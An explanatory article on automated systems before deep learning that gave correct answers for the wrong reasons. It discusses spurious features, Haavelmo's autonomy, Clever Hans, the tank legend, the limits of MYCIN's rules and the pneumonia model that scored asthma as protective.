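# Right outputs for the wrong reasons in automated systems before deep learning

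## What it means for a system to be right for the wrong reason

An automated system is right for the wrong reason when its answers are correct but depend on something other than what its builders or users believe. This is called a *reason mismatch*. A mismatch may do no harm for years while circumstances stay the same. If they change, the answers can go wrong without warning, because nobody had cause to suspect a problem after a long record of correct answers.

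Most current research on the problem concerns deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which has dominated artificial intelligence since the early 2010s. But hospitals, lenders, investment funds and websites tried out much simpler systems from the 1970s onward, and some of those had the same fault. Because these systems had fewer inputs, people could often work out afterwards what the answers were based on.

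### Rules, statistics and features

In a rule-based system, people write the rules, such as "if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis." An expert system is a rule-based program that contains the rules of specialists in one narrow field. In a statistical system, the builders supply past cases with known outcomes, and a fitting procedure chooses a weight for each input so that the outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Credit scoring is a familiar example.

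Hand-written rules and fitted models can both be right for the wrong reason. Specialists may write a rule that works because of some local habit they never thought to mention. A fitting procedure gives weight to any input that improves the match with past cases, whatever the reason for the improvement.

A *feature* is an item of input, such as a patient's age. The *development conditions* are the people, places, period and practices that supplied the system's data or rules, and the *deployment conditions* are the circumstances in which people use its outputs. A *spurious feature* correlates with the right answer under some conditions but has no stable connection to it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a spurious feature carries information about the answer during training that the sound features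 lack, but carries none during deployment.

Such features have several origins. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Its running example is a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a watery background often indicates a waterbird, though waterbirds also appear on land. If every waterbird photograph also carried a photographer's signature, the signature would indicate a waterbird only in that collection. *Selection*, in which outcomes are recorded for only a non-random subset of cases, also creates artificial links. In *confounding*, a third factor, such as medical treatment, produces or hides the link between a feature and an outcome, which is how one pneumonia model came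 to score asthma as protective. Builders also often need a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of one they cannot measure directly, and the link between the two can weaken.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. According to the survey, the background would be the relevant feature if the task were to sort the birds by habitat. The same photographs could be used for either task, so the data alone cannot determine whether the background is spurious.

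A reason mismatch differs from both plain error and luck. Plain error shows up as wrong answers in the conditions that the builders tested. Bad luck can make a sound method look wrong. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain will see a dry day one time in ten, so the dry day is no evidence of a bad method. A worthless rule may also get its first ten cases right by luck, but its score will fall towards chance with more cases. Testing more cases under the same conditions doesn't expose a reason mismatch, because the link behind the answers is real for as long as those conditions last.

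The mismatch also lies partly in what people believe about the system. Suppose two hospitals use the same program, and its answers depend on local admission practice. Staff at the first hospital know this, so they can stop using the program when the practice changes. The mismatch arises at the second hospital, where staff think the program measures the severity of an illness, even if it has been right just as often there so far.

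### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients into seriously ill and not seriously ill, and half of its patients belong in each group. A blood test is right for 80% of patients, at this hospital and everywhere else. The colour of the admission form is right for 95%, because the nurses happen to put patients who worry them on red forms. Later the hospital changes its stationery, and the nurses take whichever form is on top of the pile. The colour is then right for 50% of patients, which is no better than chance.

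If the blood test and the form colour err independently of each other, patients divide as follows.

| | During development | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76% | 40% |
| Only the blood test right | 4% | 40% |
| Only the form colour right | 19% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 10% |

During development, the blood test and the form colour disagree on 23 of every 100 patients, and the colour is right for 19 of those 23.

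A careful builder would run a *held-out test*, which means setting aside some of the data, building the system with the rest, and checking its answers on the part set aside. This guards against a system that has merely memorised its cases. It doesn't help here, because the same nurses used the same red forms for the held-out patients. A rule that uses the colour scores about 95%, and a rule that uses the blood test about 80%. Even with only 100 held-out patients, the blood-test rule would match or beat the colour rule less than once in a thousand tests. Anyone choosing on this evidence would pick the colour rule. Once the stationery changes, that rule is right half the time, while the blood-test rule would still have scored 80%.

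More patients from the same hospital would only measure the colour's lead more precisely. That lead is 95 minus 80, or 15 points, whether or not the two features' errors are independent. The builder needs to know how the form colour will behave when the nurses' habits change, and no amount of data from the development conditions contains that information.

Supplying both features does not help either. The best possible combination would assign a probability of about 99% to the shared answer when the blood test and the colour agree, and about 83% to the colour's answer when they disagree. Its output would therefore match the colour for every patient. After the change, it would be right for 80% of the patients on whom the features agree and 20% of those on whom they disagree, but its stated probabilities would stay the same.

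*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with a similar hospital. The accuracy of its model for predicting readmissions falls from 88% at home to 62% at a partner hospital because the model uses the day of the week. Weekend triage at the home hospital concentrated the more severe cases, but the partner has a different policy. The paper notes that standard evaluation would not catch this.

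A rule that is right for the wrong reason can do worse than chance when conditions change. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses a case with one stable feature, wrong 25% of the time everywhere, and one unstable feature, wrong 10% of the time in one set of training data and 20% in another. A rule fitted to both sets together always gives the answer that matches the unstable feature. If that feature's relation to the right answer then reverses, so that it is wrong 90% of the time, the rule is also wrong 90% of the time. The only sign of the fault in the training data was the difference between 10% and 20%, and pooling the two sets hid it. The example simplifies a task from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in which handwritten digits were coloured red or green and the colour predicted the label better than the shape did.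 A network trained on those digits in the ordinary way fell below chance once the relation between colour and label reversed.

Tanaka and colleagues measured the effect by changing test problems in a way that kept the right answers the same. Their models predicted which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values doesn't change their performance. On a measure where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, a model with all the available features scored 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. Choosing between the models by their scores on ordinary problems would therefore select the one that does worse on stretched problems.

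### Haavelmo's car

Economists had encountered this problem long before. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explained it using the example of a car. According to Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, economists widely regard Haavelmo's work as the foundation document of modern econometrics, the statistical study of economic relations.

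Suppose someone measures a car's top speed at each throttle setting on a flat, dry road. The resulting formula may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a prescribed speed. But Trygve Haavelmo would not have recommended this to someone who wanted to understand cars, because the formula leaves the inner mechanism a mystery and might fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. He mentioned only changes to the car, but the same reasoning applies to the road, since measurements from a flat, dry surface don't show the top speed on a steep or icy one.

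Haavelmo said the formula lacked *autonomy*, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by his teacher Ragnar Frisch. A relation has more autonomy when it would hold under a wider range of possible arrangements of the world. The throttle formula has little autonomy because it holds only while many other relations also hold, some of them temporary. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a lot because they describe some parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others.

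Haavelmo also explained why the problem doesn't show up in past data. A factor has *potential* influence if changing it would change the result, and *factual* influence if it varied in the data and changed the result. The slope of the road has a large potential influence on a car's speed, but no factual influence in tests on level ground. A fitting procedure can detect only factual influence. Haavelmo observed that economic data often seem to follow simpler relations than theory would suggest, so researchers discard factors that would have explained why those relations later broke down.

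Unlike the red form, the throttle is a genuine cause, because pressing it makes the car go faster. So a system can depend on a genuine cause and still have a reason mismatch if its users are wrong about which other conditions must continue to hold.

### Clever Hans

The best-known investigation of right answers with a wrong explanation concerned a horse named Hans. In 1904 Hans, who belonged to a Mr von Osten in Berlin, was drawing crowds by tapping out answers to sums with his hoof. He also appeared to read, spell, know the calendar and analyse musical chords. He answered strangers even when his owner was absent, which made fraud hard to believe. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that it had found no tricks.

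*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the systematic tests that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran between 13 October and 29 November 1904. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer, alternating the two conditions so that fatigue or bad temper in the horse could not explain a difference. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests if not. For sums, two people each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, but 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the sums knowing the totals.

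The calendar questions nearly misled the experimenters. Hans gave the correct day of the week for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out, but the horse's keeper was standing by and later said he had known those four answers. Builders of statistical systems call this *leakage*, meaning that information unavailable in real use reaches the system while it is being built or tested.

Pfungst next used large blinders to vary whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. In 11 further tests, Pfungst could not tell because the horse strained to look round, so he counted those separately. The treatment of doubtful tests mattered in an earlier series with smaller blinders, where they made up 39 of 108 tests and Hans was right in 72% of them. Von Osten counted the doubtful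 tests as unseen, which made the horse appear to be right more than half the time without seeing the questioner, so sight seemed unnecessary.

The cue was a slight movement of the head. Questioners leaned forward a little after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose, and found he could make Hans give any answer he chose.

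Von Osten believed the horse could hear questions he spoke only inwardly, and he had tested this. With the sound supposedly blocked, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. With the sound unblocked, all 28 were right, as he had predicted. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the sound supposedly blocked, and just as many when he did not ask the question even inwardly. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. The test had confirmed a false explanation because von Osten, who believed it, was unknowingly giving the horse the signals.

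Thousands of spectators had watched Hans over many months, but their observations were all of the same kind, because someone who knew the answer was nearly always in view. Pfungst needed fewer than a hundred trials with the number cards because in half of them nobody in view knew the answer. Machine learning researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of recorded speech in medical diagnosis, applies the name to models that perform strongly by exploiting unintended features that happen to correlate with the right labels in a dataset.

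### The tank legend

A more popular example has much weaker evidence behind it. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network classified every picture correctly, even held-out ones, but failed on a new batch. Someone then noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken in one kind of weather and the pictures of empty woods in another, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

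The earliest known printed version of the tank story is in Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, which calls it a legend and gives no source. *Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blog post on the story's origin, notes that Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in another 1992 book, but without the word "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the fullest search so far, collected dozens of tellings and found no primary source for any of them. The tellings disagree on almost every detail, including whether the pictures date from the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the network picked up on the weather, the time of day or the way the film was developed. One man recalled hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network.

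The search did turn up a real project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system in the early 1960s to recognise tanks in aerial photographs and published a paper on it in 1964. By Kanal's account, it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither man mentioned a failure, and related work from 1962 already used image processing that removed overall brightness. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that the story came from him. At a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, he had stood up after a talk on tank detection and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that people later repeated his suggestion as fact. This is plausible, but the link between his meeting and Kanal and Randall's project is a guess.

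The story has no value as evidence, although nobody can prove that no such failure ever happened, especially when classified reports are involved. Documented cases can take its place. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examined an image classifier of a type older than deep learning, trained on a public collection of photographs. The classifier labelled horses correctly, largely because many of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer labelled it as a horse.

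## MYCIN: correct medical advice without the reasons behind it

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for bacterial infections of the blood and later also for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat these infections before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work out which organisms were likely and choose drugs to cover them. Specialists supplied its rules in terms any doctor could read, but mostly left out why the rules were true.

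### From goal to question

Each rule had a list of conditions and a conclusion. Rule 543 had four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, drugs that reduce inflammation and weaken the immune system. If all four held, the program concluded that the organism might be *E. coli* (with a strength of 0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

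MYCIN applied its rules by *backward chaining*, starting from a goal and working back to the facts needed to reach it. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN took the following steps.

1. The goal was to find the organisms causing the infection, and rule 543 could help with that.
2. The program had already established the first three conditions, so it needed to know whether the patient was receiving corticosteroids.
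3. Under rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. The program therefore needed to know about immunosuppression.
4. Under rule 343, a patient who is not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, is definitely not immunosuppressed.
5. The program asked the doctor whether the patient was a compromised host.

When the doctor answered no, the program concluded that the patient was not immunosuppressed and had not received steroids, and it dropped rule 543 without asking about steroids. This saved a question, but it relied on the doctor knowing that steroids weaken a patient's defences. A doctor who had forgotten this might answer no for a patient on steroids, and the program would conclude with full certainty that the patient was not taking them.

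The strengths attached to conclusions were called *certainty factors*. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a 1984 book by MYCIN's builders, a positive certainty factor would, if it dealt only in probabilities, be roughly

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. The factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If *E. coli* had a probability of 20% beforehand, a factor of 0.4 would remove 40% of the other 80 points and raise it to 52%.

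In practice, the specialists' figures combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated, and the builders could not get them to give the two separately. The program also ignored conclusions with a total strength below 0.2, to avoid asking questions for very little gain. Two rules of 0.1 for the same organism combine to 0.19, just below the cut-off, because the second removes a tenth of the doubt left by the first. The builders sometimes chose a rule's factor with this cut-off in mind. A later reader who saw 0.1 in a rule could not tell whether it reflected the medical evidence, the danger of leaving the organism untreated, or the cut-off.

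Doctors could type WHY when MYCIN asked a question, and it would print the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again produced the next rule up the chain. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reasoned in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (1977) that printing the rules can serve as an explanation if they adequately show why the program took an action.

### The blinded evaluation

MYCIN gave good advice. An earlier test on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the best treatment. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the source of each prescription.

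A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of the viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous forms. Five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the researchers used to run MYCIN. MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatments the patients had actually received brought the total to ten sets. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced some of them.

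| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
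| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, so the study is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. A rejected prescription was also not always a clear mistake. In one case MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin alone, while the other four judges wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The doctors who had treated the patients also never missed a treatable organism, but they tended to give several broad drugs at once. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

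Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small number, though they also reported tests on several hundred others. The judges rated prescriptions without seeing the reasoning behind them, so even a larger study of the same kind would not have shown whether that reasoning was sound.

### Teaching from the rules

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, built a tutoring program called GUIDON that took medical students through cases using MYCIN's rules and explanations. He reports that it was "completely surprising" how little the explanations could help a student, since the team had assumed that rules good enough to solve hard cases would be good enough to teach from.

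One short rule that puzzled him prohibited prescribing tetracycline, a common antibiotic, to patients under eight years old. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth and permanently blackens the teeth, which people regard as an undesirable change to the body. None of this was in the rule, so a student who typed WHY would see the rule again, or the goal it served, but nothing about teeth.

When the team asked the doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. They had not deliberately held anything back. The steps between the patient's age and the decision are the same in nearly every case, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them each time.

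People can also use a sound rule for a false reason. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful and the explanation still helps people remember it.

A different problem appeared in rule 535, which linked alcoholism to particular kinds of bacterial meningitis. Its fourth condition was that the patient was over 17, and its fifth was that the patient was an alcoholic. Age has no part in the medical argument, which is that alcoholics are more likely to breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs and have weaker defences against the bacteria. The age condition came before the alcoholism condition so that the program would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic. It relied on a social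 assumption, that people under 18 don't have drinking problems, but nothing in the rule distinguished it from the medical criteria. Under this rule, a 16-year-old who drank heavily would get the same result as one who never drank. Clancey noted that the link between age and alcoholism was uncertain and should have had its own certainty factor.

The order of a rule's conditions sometimes reflected a strategy too. About 40 rules for bacterial meningitis began with the same three conditions as rule 543. Because "the infection is meningitis" came before "the meningitis is bacterial", the program settled the general diagnosis before the specific one, much as a doctor would. The program had no record of this strategy and could not explain it.

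The order of the rules themselves was usually arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it considered alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student watching the questions appear could not tell which sequences were sensible and which were accidental.

The same omissions made the program hard to change. One rule was a table that divided the protein level in the spinal fluid into five bands. For each band, it gave separate strengths for three or all four of the viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous forms of meningitis. A specialist summarised the table by saying that a level below 40 made him think of a virus, and a level above 100 made him think of the other three. The general principle behind this was that infection in the membranes stimulates protein production. Someone new to the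 program would need both the summary and the principle to change any number safely, and the table contained neither.

*Major Lessons from This Work* describes a further consequence of writing everything in one form. The program could not distinguish a causal link, such as streptomycin causing deafness, from a definition, a statistical correlation or a coincidence. As an example of coincidence, the builders suggested that a higher proportion of left-handed people than right-handed people might have caught *E. coli* at their hospital. Written as a rule, this would have looked just like the rule about steroids. Human authors would probably leave out such a rule, but a procedure that fits rules to data might include it.

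MYCIN's files had space for an author's justification and references to the medical literature. But the program treated these as plain text, which it could print but not use in its reasoning.

### When the usual answer is wrong

Suppose a seven-year-old has a potentially fatal infection that tetracycline would treat. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving tetracycline to young children is meant to prevent discoloured teeth can weigh that harm against the child's death and give the drug. In Clancey's words, "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it." MYCIN had the rule but no information about the harm it was meant to prevent, so it couldn't weigh that harm against the danger of the infection. Its builders could have added an exception for this case, but they would have had to foresee every other exception too.

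Circumstances can also change in ways that no rule anticipates. A fungus found in California's San Joaquin Valley can cause meningitis, and doctors normally look for it in people who have been there. A few years before Clancey wrote, unusual winds carried the fungus to the San Francisco Bay Area, and cases appeared among people who had not travelled to the valley. Travel was no longer a reliable sign of exposure. A specialist who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of the new cases, but Clancey judged that MYCIN's rules could not diagnose them.

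In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy gave an example of a MYCIN answer that was correct in a narrow sense. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. Cholera kills through rapid fluid loss, and antibiotics do not replace the lost fluid.

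In the same lecture, McCarthy listed the kinds of thing the program could represent, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not illness or death. Its task was to find drugs that would kill the likely organisms. For many blood infections and for bacterial meningitis, killing the organisms is a large part of saving the patient, so a user could easily believe that the program took the patient's survival into account. With cholera, however, a treatment can kill the bacteria without saving the patient.

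The example has limits as evidence. Cholera was not among the infections the Stanford group had built MYCIN to handle, and McCarthy himself added that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. He thought the program did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limitations, but he complained that it gave no sign of having reached them. On another occasion he entered amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, as the source of a sample from a male patient, and the program accepted it.

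### Putting the reasons back

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored medical facts separately from the strategy for using them. One general instruction was to pursue unusual causes after considering common ones. When bacterial meningitis was the current hypothesis, NEOMYCIN looked up which organisms were listed as unusual causes, then investigated them. The instruction contained no medical facts, so it could apply to other diseases, and a tutor could teach it as a strategy. Separating the facts from the strategy took many hours with the original rule writers, who had to explain what each condition was for.

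This recovered the strategy but not the causes. Clancey compared NEOMYCIN with several other systems of the period and found that none of them used the causal models, statistics or general knowledge that justified its rules. He also wrote a separate program that restated the 40 rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained how organisms could pass from the mouth to the lungs, but readers had to work out for themselves how the organisms got from the lungs to the brain.

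William Swartout worked on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a small gap between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. If a patient had too much calcium in the blood, the program reduced the dose by multiplying it by 0.75. It could describe that step when asked, but not justify it. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compared this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had used the reason for the reduction when they wrote the program, but they left it out of the code because the program could run without it.

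His system, XPLAIN, started with the reasons and wrote the program from them. People supplied it with causal facts and general principles of treatment. One causal fact was that digitalis, high calcium and low potassium all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. One principle was to give less of a drug when a patient has a condition that adds to the drug's dangerous effects.

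XPLAIN searched the causal facts for conditions that fitted this principle and found two, high calcium and low potassium. It generated instructions to check for each and reduce the dose if either was present, and kept a record of how it derived them. When a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's potassium level, it used that record to describe the danger to the heart.

Swartout used XPLAIN to rewrite large parts of the digitalis program. Because the causal facts were separate from the principles, a programmer could correct a fact and regenerate the affected instructions, or apply the same principle to another drug. But the derivation showed only that the instructions followed from what people had supplied. If someone had entered a false fact about calcium, XPLAIN would have produced a wrong instruction and justified it just as clearly. The developer also had to supply any numerical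 weights XPLAIN needed, so those still had no derivation.

*Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes another use for such records. When a system gave a wrong answer, its recorded justifications could help it find the faulty belief behind the rule that caused the error.

### Missing reasons and false ones

MYCIN is only partly a case of reason mismatch. Clancey regarded its core rules as a condensed form of the specialists' causal knowledge, and they did not rest on anything like the red admission form. Steroids, for example, do make patients more vulnerable to organisms that normally live in the body. The steroid rule is closer to the case of Haavelmo's throttle, where a real cause produces the expected result only while other conditions hold. The builders overestimated how much of the specialists' understanding the rules contained,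 and had expected that a student could learn medicine from a list of them.

There is also no evidence that the missing reasons harmed a patient. The team planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and stopped work on its infectious disease rules in 1978. The doctor had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions in each consultation, though other computers in the same building could have supplied some of them. The failures were found in teaching, in changing the rules, and in cases that critics imagined or constructed. The outbreak in the Bay Area was real, but Clancey did not report running the program on those patients. It is therefore impossible to say how often the missing reasons would have led to a bad prescription in ordinary use, or how often the doctor in charge would have noticed.

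Leaving out the reasons behind the rules also had advantages. Clancey thought the simple, uniform rules might have been an important part of MYCIN's success, because the team could write and test them quickly. Specialists seldom reason from first principles in routine cases, and a student who always tried to would be slow.

Clancey later became less confident that the reasons could simply be written down. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he still defended his distinction between a rule, the strategy for using it and the knowledge that supports it. But he now saw a justification as a *design rationale*, an account of why the builders chose this version of a rule given what had gone wrong with the previous one in use, rather than an objective record of why the rule is correct. People can produce any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances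 change, so a justification written in 1975 cannot guarantee that the rule will still be right later.

He also saw a drawback to spelling out more conditions. A doctor might follow the general advice to ask a broad question before a narrow one. The builders could limit that advice to circumstances that make it sensible, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the narrow finding is rare. But the program would then need information about both conditions, and it would stop following the advice in other situations where it might have helped.

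As a young researcher, Clancey had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know", after three of the doctors on the project. He wrote that if he were starting again, he would give medical students the original program before building any tutor. He would show them cases it handled well, then challenge them to find new cases in the clinic that it could not handle and explain why it failed.

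## A pneumonia model that learned asthma was protective

MYCIN's rules came from specialists. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University fitted models to hospital records instead. They found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This pattern was accurate for the records, but acting on it would have been dangerous.

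### Finding the patients who could go home

About 3 million people in the United States had pneumonia each year, and hospitals admitted around 900,000 of them. Many could have recovered at home, more cheaply and comfortably, if doctors had been able to identify them reliably. The Cost-Effective Health Care project therefore aimed to rank patients by their probability of death. Doctors could then consider the patients at least risk for home treatment, as Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell explained in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present* (1995).

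The records covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 23 states from July 1987 to December 1988. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. Clinical experts chose 46 features for each patient, such as age, other diseases, pulse, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers fitted their models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

All 14,199 patients had been treated in hospital. The project needed to know who would survive at home, but the records showed only who had survived in hospital, so the team used death in hospital as a proxy. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) explicitly assumes that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have removed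 the need for this assumption, but the team considered such a trial unethical because it would probably have sent some severely ill patients home.

The timing of the measurements was also a problem, because the database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, and some of these may date from after the decision to admit. Members of the project also disagreed about which results a doctor would have when making that decision. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues wrote in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that an emergency doctor typically has all the chosen features. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell included blood counts and blood gases among the results that arrive only after admission, and did not use them as inputs. If they were right, the models that used these results benefited from leakage.

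### How accurate the models were

The team compared eight methods, including logistic regression and a neural network. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A neural network passes the features through a layer of intermediate units before making a prediction. The 1997 network had eight such units and about 600 weights, so no single weight captured asthma's effect on the result.

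A common measure of accuracy for such models is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". The curve shows the share of deaths a model correctly flags and the share of survivors it wrongly flags at every possible cut-off between low and high risk. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The held-out patients included 451 who died and 3,901 who survived, which makes about 1.76 million pairs. A model with an AUC of 0.86 ranks about 86% of those pairs correctly.

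The project's best-known figures are an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a reanalysis of the project's data, quoted them, but they don't come from the 14,199 patients. They match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used 2,287 other patients, some of them treated at home, and predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. In that study, logistic regression scored 0.829 when fitted to 800 patients but 0.774 when fitted to 1,601. The researchers suggested that their way of selecting its features might have caused the drop, so much of the gap between the two models may reflect one poor fit of the logistic regression.

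On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02. The 1997 comparison used a different measure: the researchers took the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. All eight models' results were within one percentage point of each other. When about 30% of patients were selected this way, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died.

### The asthma rule

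One of the eight methods produced rules that a person could read. A program called RL searched the records for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk." A second program chose a subset of these rules. When the chosen rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, a vote that gave stronger rules more weight decided between them.

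The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. Ambrosino and colleagues therefore set a higher penalty for a low-risk label on a patient who died than for a high-risk label on a survivor. When the first penalty was 30 times the second, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them had died.

Rich Caruana, who trained the project's neural networks, recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the rule program one night produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they had probably admitted these patients at once, possibly to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their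 breathing and tend to seek help sooner. Early and aggressive treatment had apparently brought their death rate below that of other patients.

This is confounding by treatment. Patients with asthma received better care, which made them more likely to survive. None of the 46 features recorded the care a patient received, so the fitting procedure attributed its effect to asthma. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home might have withheld the treatment that made asthma patients' scores low.

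To illustrate how large the harm could be, here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a hospital has always given intensive care to pneumonia patients with asthma, and 6% of them die, but 20% would die under ordinary care. Among other pneumonia patients, 11% die.

| | Patients | Deaths in the records | Deaths if patients with asthma get ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | 60 | 200 |
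| Without asthma | 9,000 | 990 | 990 |

A model fitted to these records would predict a 6% risk of death for patients with asthma and 11% for everyone else, and both figures would match the death rates among held-out patients from the same hospital. If the hospital then gave only ordinary care to anyone with a predicted risk below 8%, another 140 patients would die.

The dangerous model would also have the higher AUC. A model that used only asthma and ranked patients with asthma as safer would score 0.52 on the records. One that ranked them as more at risk, which is the correct order for deciding who needs intensive care, would score 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

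Refitting the model after the change would correct the error only temporarily. The new records would show a 20% death rate for patients with asthma, so the hospital would restore their intensive care. Their death rate would then fall to 6%, and the next model would rate them as low risk again.

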